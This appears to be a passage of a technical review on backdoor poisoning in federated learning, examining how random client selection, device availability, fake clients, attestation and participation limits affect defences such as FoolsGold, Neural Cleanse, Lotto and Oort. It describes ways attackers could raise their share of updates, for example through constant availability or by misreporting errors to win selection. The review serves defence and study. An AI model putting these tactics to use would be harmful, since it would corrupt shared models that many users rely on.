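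This is the most direct test of whether a defence depends on the number of clients per round, but it covers only one easy dataset. Lian and colleagues tried a different form of pruning on photographs, using 100 clean images on the server, and had less success. The attack's success rate fell only from 87.0% to 85.6%, while accuracy fell by about five points. They did not combine pruning with Wu and colleagues' treatment of extreme weights.

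Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the model to ignore it, reduced the attack success rate to 20.9%. When the trigger's pieces were in the four corners of the image, the rate after repair was 35.4% if every attacker had used the complete trigger and 58.4% if each had used one piece. Attackers had entered the rounds in the same way in both cases, so this difference came from the form of the trigger rather than from client selection.

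### Which defences depend on the draw

The table shows what each defence needs from random selection. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the defence works.

| Defence | What it needs from the draw |
|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, FLAME, *FAROS* | Few enough attackers in each round, and always fewer than half |
| FoolsGold | Attackers that resemble one another and can be compared |
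| FLDetector | Repeated updates from the same client |
| Norm clipping, FLTrust, BackdoorIndicator, watermark test | No particular mix of clients, because the server treats each update separately |
| Voting among separately trained models | Groups drawn before training, fewer than half of them with an attacker |
| Pruning after training | Nothing during training, but mostly honest clients in the later vote |

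In a small system, the defences in the first row can fail when a draw happens to include too many attackers. That risk almost disappears in a system of ten million phones, but FoolsGold and FLDetector then have almost no client history to compare.

Random client selection affects even defences that treat each update separately, because it determines how many malicious updates arrive and how much time passes between them.

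## Whether deployed systems select clients at random

Every probability given so far assumes that each client is equally likely to be selected. Companies that run federated learning on phones have published descriptions of their procedures, which show that this is only partly true. The server may draw at random, but only from the phones connected at that moment, and it may use only the results that arrive before a deadline.

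### Google's original procedure

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* describes the system Google was running in 2019, with about 10 million phones active each day. Phones can train only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and tens of thousands of them may report to the server within one time window. The server typically picks a few hundred by reservoir sampling, which draws a uniform random sample from a stream of unknown length, and tells the others when to try again.

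The server invites 30% more phones than it needs, because 6% to 10% drop out on average and others are slow. In a log of about 1.5 million training sessions, 75% ended with an accepted update, 22% finished after the server had closed the round and 2% were interrupted.

The draw is uniform among connected phones, but which phones are connected depends on their owners' habits, and a phone's result may not count if the phone is too slow. The paper acknowledges that this could bias the model. Phones needed a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory, and in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection. In a mostly American population, the number of phones taking part varied fourfold over 24 hours, because phones are more often idle and charging at night.

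### Later systems at Meta, Apple and Google

*Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at Meta that can train without rounds. The server keeps a set number of phones training at once, replaces each one as it finishes, and updates the model whenever it has received enough results. It still uses late results but adjusts their weight for age, which avoids a bias against slow phones, which tended to hold more training examples. When the server discarded late results instead, a measure of the model's prediction error rose by 53% for some of the worst-served clients (the 99th percentile). Without rounds, the hypergeometric formula doesn't apply directly, because a fast phone can finish and become available again while a slow one is still training.

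*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) reports that Apple admits only genuine devices whose owners have opted in, and notes that the opt-in may introduce bias. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, by Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), describes a more recent Apple model that chooses which app should answer a voice assistant request. Each training task can specify which stored records qualify, for example by operating-system version, so a phone without matching records can't contribute. In simulations, 5,000 to 10,000 devices per round worked well. The paper gives little detail on how Apple's server chooses among eligible devices.

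The clearest evidence that Google doesn't select clients uniformly at random comes from work on privacy. Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee if the server samples clients uniformly at random. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain that Google's keyboard team could not rely on this because the phones' own conditions limit the server's control over which phones take part. The team used a training method whose guarantee doesn't require uniform sampling. Daly and colleagues describe the same limitation in their 2024 retrospective.

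Participation was uneven in the older system when Google trained its Japanese keyboard model. Each round used 6,500 phones, and phones took part 19.5 million times in total. A uniform draw from all the available phones would have reached about 15 million different phones, but only 8.5 million took part, an average of 2.3 times each.

Rounds of this size also include attackers more often than in the example of 100 phones per round. If 0.01% of the phones drawn are malicious, a round of 6,500 contains 0.65 malicious phones on average, and nearly half of all rounds contain at least one. Each malicious update has only 1/6,500 of the weight in an equal average.

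A phone's availability matters less in Google's newer system, because the server first collects the phones' data and then decides when to use each upload. For the same Japanese model, Daly and colleagues (2026) report 17.8 million uploads in about six days. The server used all of them, and only about 1.7 million a second time, to fill 19.5 million turns. A phone that is connected all day therefore gets no real advantage over one that connects once that week. But the attacker also no longer depends on chance selection, because every compromised phone that uploads in time contributes to the model. A compromised phone can no longer enlarge its update, however.

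### How availability changes the attacker's share

Suppose 100 of 10,000 phones are malicious. Honest phones are available 10% of the time and malicious ones 50%. At a typical moment, 990 honest phones and 50 malicious ones are connected, so Maric and Abbas's formula gives the attacker

$$\frac{50}{990 + 50} \approx 4.8\%$$

of the phones the server can choose from, although it controls only 1% of all phones. The hypergeometric formula still describes the server's draw if $N$ and $M$ count only connected phones.

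Closing rounds early can increase this share further. If the server invites 1,300 phones, about 62 of them will be malicious. If the server keeps only the first 1,000 results and all 62 malicious phones are among the first 1,000 to respond, they supply 6.2% of the accepted updates. Inviting 130% of the required phones can therefore multiply the attacker's share by at most 1.3.

Daily habits affect when malicious updates arrive. Suppose the number of honest phones connected varies from 396 by day to 1,584 at night, with the same average of 990, while the attacker keeps 50 phones connected throughout. The attacker's share is then 11% by day and 3% at night. Google's system completes more rounds when more phones are available, so the attacker's average share over all rounds stays near 4.8%, but daytime rounds include more of the attacker's phones. This may help a backdoor, since honest updates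 have less chance to weaken it between malicious ones.

*Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (2020) compares simulated training under realistic phone conditions with training that ignores differences between phones. The busiest 30% of phones did 81% of the computation under realistic conditions and 54% otherwise, although the server selected phones at random in both cases. The difference was mainly due to whether phones met the conditions for training, not how powerful they were. An attacker with 1% of the phones would do 2.7% of the computation if its phones matched the average of the busiest 30%. It might do more if it kept its phones connected.

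### Fake clients and attestation

Random selection doesn't keep out fake clients, which Mozaffari and colleagues estimate cost about a dollar each. In a simulation with 3,400 honest clients, they added 179, 378 or 850 fake ones, making 5%, 10% or 20% of all clients malicious. Under one of the combining rules they tested, the model's accuracy fell by 2.6, 4.9 and 9.5 percentage points, respectively.

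Fake clients can also claim to be available all the time. If the 378 fake clients, a tenth of those registered, were always connected and the 3,400 honest ones were connected 10% of the time, the server would have 718 connected clients to choose from, and 53% of them would be fake.

Google and Apple counter fake clients with attestation, which is cryptographic evidence from the device that its hardware and software are genuine. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* explains that Google wanted phones to take part anonymously, which ruled out checking users' identities. Attestation keeps out emulated phones and modified apps, and gives some protection against compromised devices. It doesn't stop someone from using many genuine phones to steer the model, a threat the paper leaves open. The owner of those phones doesn't need to misreport their availability, because they can be left idle, charging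 and on Wi-Fi all day.

Attestation can also cover the training itself. Daly and colleagues (2026) mention Intel's OpenFL, which runs clients' training in protected hardware so that the server can check which code produced an update. This would block updates that an attacker enlarged by changing the code, but the server still couldn't tell whether the training data had been poisoned.

Organisations such as hospitals can verify one another's identities. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes admitting only clients that pass an identity check, and tests other defences against fake hospitals for comparison. The robust combining rules failed when half or more of the clients were fake. FoolsGold, which penalises clients that resemble one another, gave identical fake clients no weight, even when they made up 60% of clients. But when each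 fake client added its own random noise, the fakes were less alike than the real hospitals, and FoolsGold penalised the hospitals. An identity check avoids this problem, but it can't stop a genuine hospital from training on false labels.

### Limits on how often a client takes part

Google's keyboard system makes each phone wait before it can contribute again. The wait is meant to protect privacy, because a model can reveal more about someone whose phone contributes often, but it also reduces the advantage of being constantly available. Xu and colleagues report that, for the Spanish model, a 24-hour wait kept a phone's turns at least 313 rounds apart. With about 4.2 million phones and 6,500 per round, that minimum could have been at most about 647 rounds.

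Google later made each phone wait six days between turns when training an English model. According to Daly and colleagues (2026), this limited any phone to eight turns over 5,000 rounds. If all the turns had been spread evenly over the 11.8 million phones that uploaded data for the newer version, each would have had about 2.8, so a phone that was always available could have had at most about three times the average.

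However, *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024) states that a timer on the phone enforces the wait. Meta's software also keeps the record of past participation on the device. The limit therefore works against attackers who tamper only with the data, but someone who fully controls a phone and can still pass attestation could reset the timer.

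### Random selection that clients can check

So far we have assumed that the server is honest. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) considers a dishonest server that selects clients it controls in order to break secure aggregation and read other clients' updates. It lets clients check that the selection was random.

Suppose 100,000 clients are registered and the server wants 100 per round. The procedure, with numbers chosen for illustration, is as follows:

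1. The server announces the round number.
2. Each client combines it with a secret key to compute a random-looking number from 0 to 999,999, along with a proof that the number is correct.
3. Clients whose number is below 1,300 claim a place, which gives about 130 candidates.
4. The server draws 100 of the candidates at random and sends the list and proofs to all of them.
5. The selected clients check the proofs and confirm that they all received the same list.

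Each pair of key and round number has only one valid result, so a client can't try again for a better one. Clients can't choose favourable keys because a separate registry issues them. The server could still cheat by dropping only honest candidates, but this would raise the share of dishonest clients by a factor of about 1.3 at most. Jiang and colleagues report that the checks lengthen a round by less than 10%.

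This protects the selection from the server, but it does little against a backdoor. Dishonest clients are selected in proportion to their share of the registered population, including any fake clients. An honest phone that is switched off can't claim its place, so constantly available attackers still have an advantage. If rounds are numbered in order, an attacker can also use its clients' keys to calculate their future results and prepare for rounds in which several of them are likely to take part, which isn't possible with ordinary random selection.

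*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) uses a public calculation to assign clients to new groups each round. Because the calculation depends only on public information, such as the round number, anyone can check the assignment or predict it in advance.

The operator of Google's newer system can't read the encrypted uploads but can see which ones each round uses. Daly and colleagues (2026) suggest hiding this in future with a verifiable shuffle, which would strengthen the privacy guarantee.

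### Servers that choose clients deliberately

Some researchers would replace the random draw altogether. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Oort*, argue that random selection wastes time on slow phones and uninformative data. Their method gives each client a score, which Jiang and colleagues write in this form:

$$U_k = n_k\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k}\ell_j^2}\;\times\;\left(\frac{\tau}{t_k}\right)^{a}$$

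Here $\ell_j$ is the model's error on the client's $j$-th example, $t_k$ is the time the client takes, and $\tau$ is the target time. The last factor applies only to clients slower than the target, and $a$ sets how heavily it penalises them. A client with 100 examples scores 50 if the error on each is 0.5, and 200 if the error on each is 2. If $a = 2$, taking twice the target time reduces the score of 200 to 50.

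A malicious client can exploit this score by misreporting its errors, which the server cannot check. It may not need to lie, because the model's initial predictions differ from the attacker's labels, so poisoned examples can produce large errors and raise the client's score. Jiang and colleagues note that an attacker can also get selected by using faster devices or better data.

They suggest excluding only the worst-scoring clients and drawing at random from the rest. If the server excludes 20% of clients, all of them honest, an attacker who controls 1% of all clients would control only 1.25% of those remaining. This loses some of the gain from choosing the best clients, but that gain is uncertain. *Stabilizing Federated Learning under Extreme Heterogeneity with HeteRo-Select* (Masud, Jahin and Hasan, 2025) reports that methods like Oort often lose accuracy late in training.

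A server can also defend against attacks by selecting clients that seem trustworthy. The survey *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) cites a method that tests each client's model on the server's own data and gives less weight to inaccurate ones. The method maintained performance when 10 of 50 clients were malicious, but a backdoored model can still pass such a test. The survey also warns that attackers can adapt to the server's selection criteria. For example, if the server favours small updates, an attacker can train the backdoor in small steps and be selected more often than honest clients.

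Attackers can also behave well until the server trusts them. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) addresses this by making a client likely to be selected only if its whole record and its last ten turns are both good. But the server has to recognise malicious updates to build these records, and its early choices are almost random. With ten of 100 clients selected per round, a client needs about 100 rounds to complete ten turns, but phones in Google's Japanese run averaged 2.3 turns in 3,000 rounds.

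Selection for data quality often favours clients with unusual data, while many backdoor defences remove unusual clients. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile these aims with Grace, a selection method proposed in *Robust federated learning client selection with combinatorial class representations and data augmentation*. Each client first applies a procedure that makes its model more resistant to backdoors, then sends the server a summary of how the model represents each class of data. The server chooses clients whose summaries complement one another and screens out any clients that look malicious.

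The paper reports more than 50% better defence performance than leading backdoor defences and up to 3.19% better accuracy than leading selection methods. The first figure is relative to other defences, so it doesn't show how often the backdoor still worked. Grace also relies on clients to carry out the first two steps. An attacker who fully controls a client can skip the protective procedure and falsify the summary, so the defence depends on the server detecting the falsification.

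### Recognising clients without identifying them

Limits on participation, trust scores and history-based detection all work better if the server can tell that a client has taken part before. Google deliberately avoids keeping that information. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) explain that the keyboard's attestation token contains no device identifier and that the federated learning service doesn't store the token. The service also discards the phone's network address before it combines the updates. These measures make it harder to link updates to a person and to notice when the same phone keeps sending suspicious ones.

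Cryptography may reduce this conflict. *FedPoP* (2025) lets a client prove that it took part in training without revealing its identity. Enforcing a participation limit would instead require proof that an anonymous client has not taken part recently. Even with that proof, a server could not build up a trust score for a client, because doing so requires linking the client's updates to one another.

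Protected hardware is another possibility. In Google's newer system, the training program can process each phone's data separately inside the hardware, while the operator receives only the results the program releases. In principle, the program could compare individual updates or keep a record for each client without showing either to the operator. Google publishes the program so that outsiders can check its privacy protections, so attackers could also study any filter written into it. However, settings the operator loads when the program runs can remain private.
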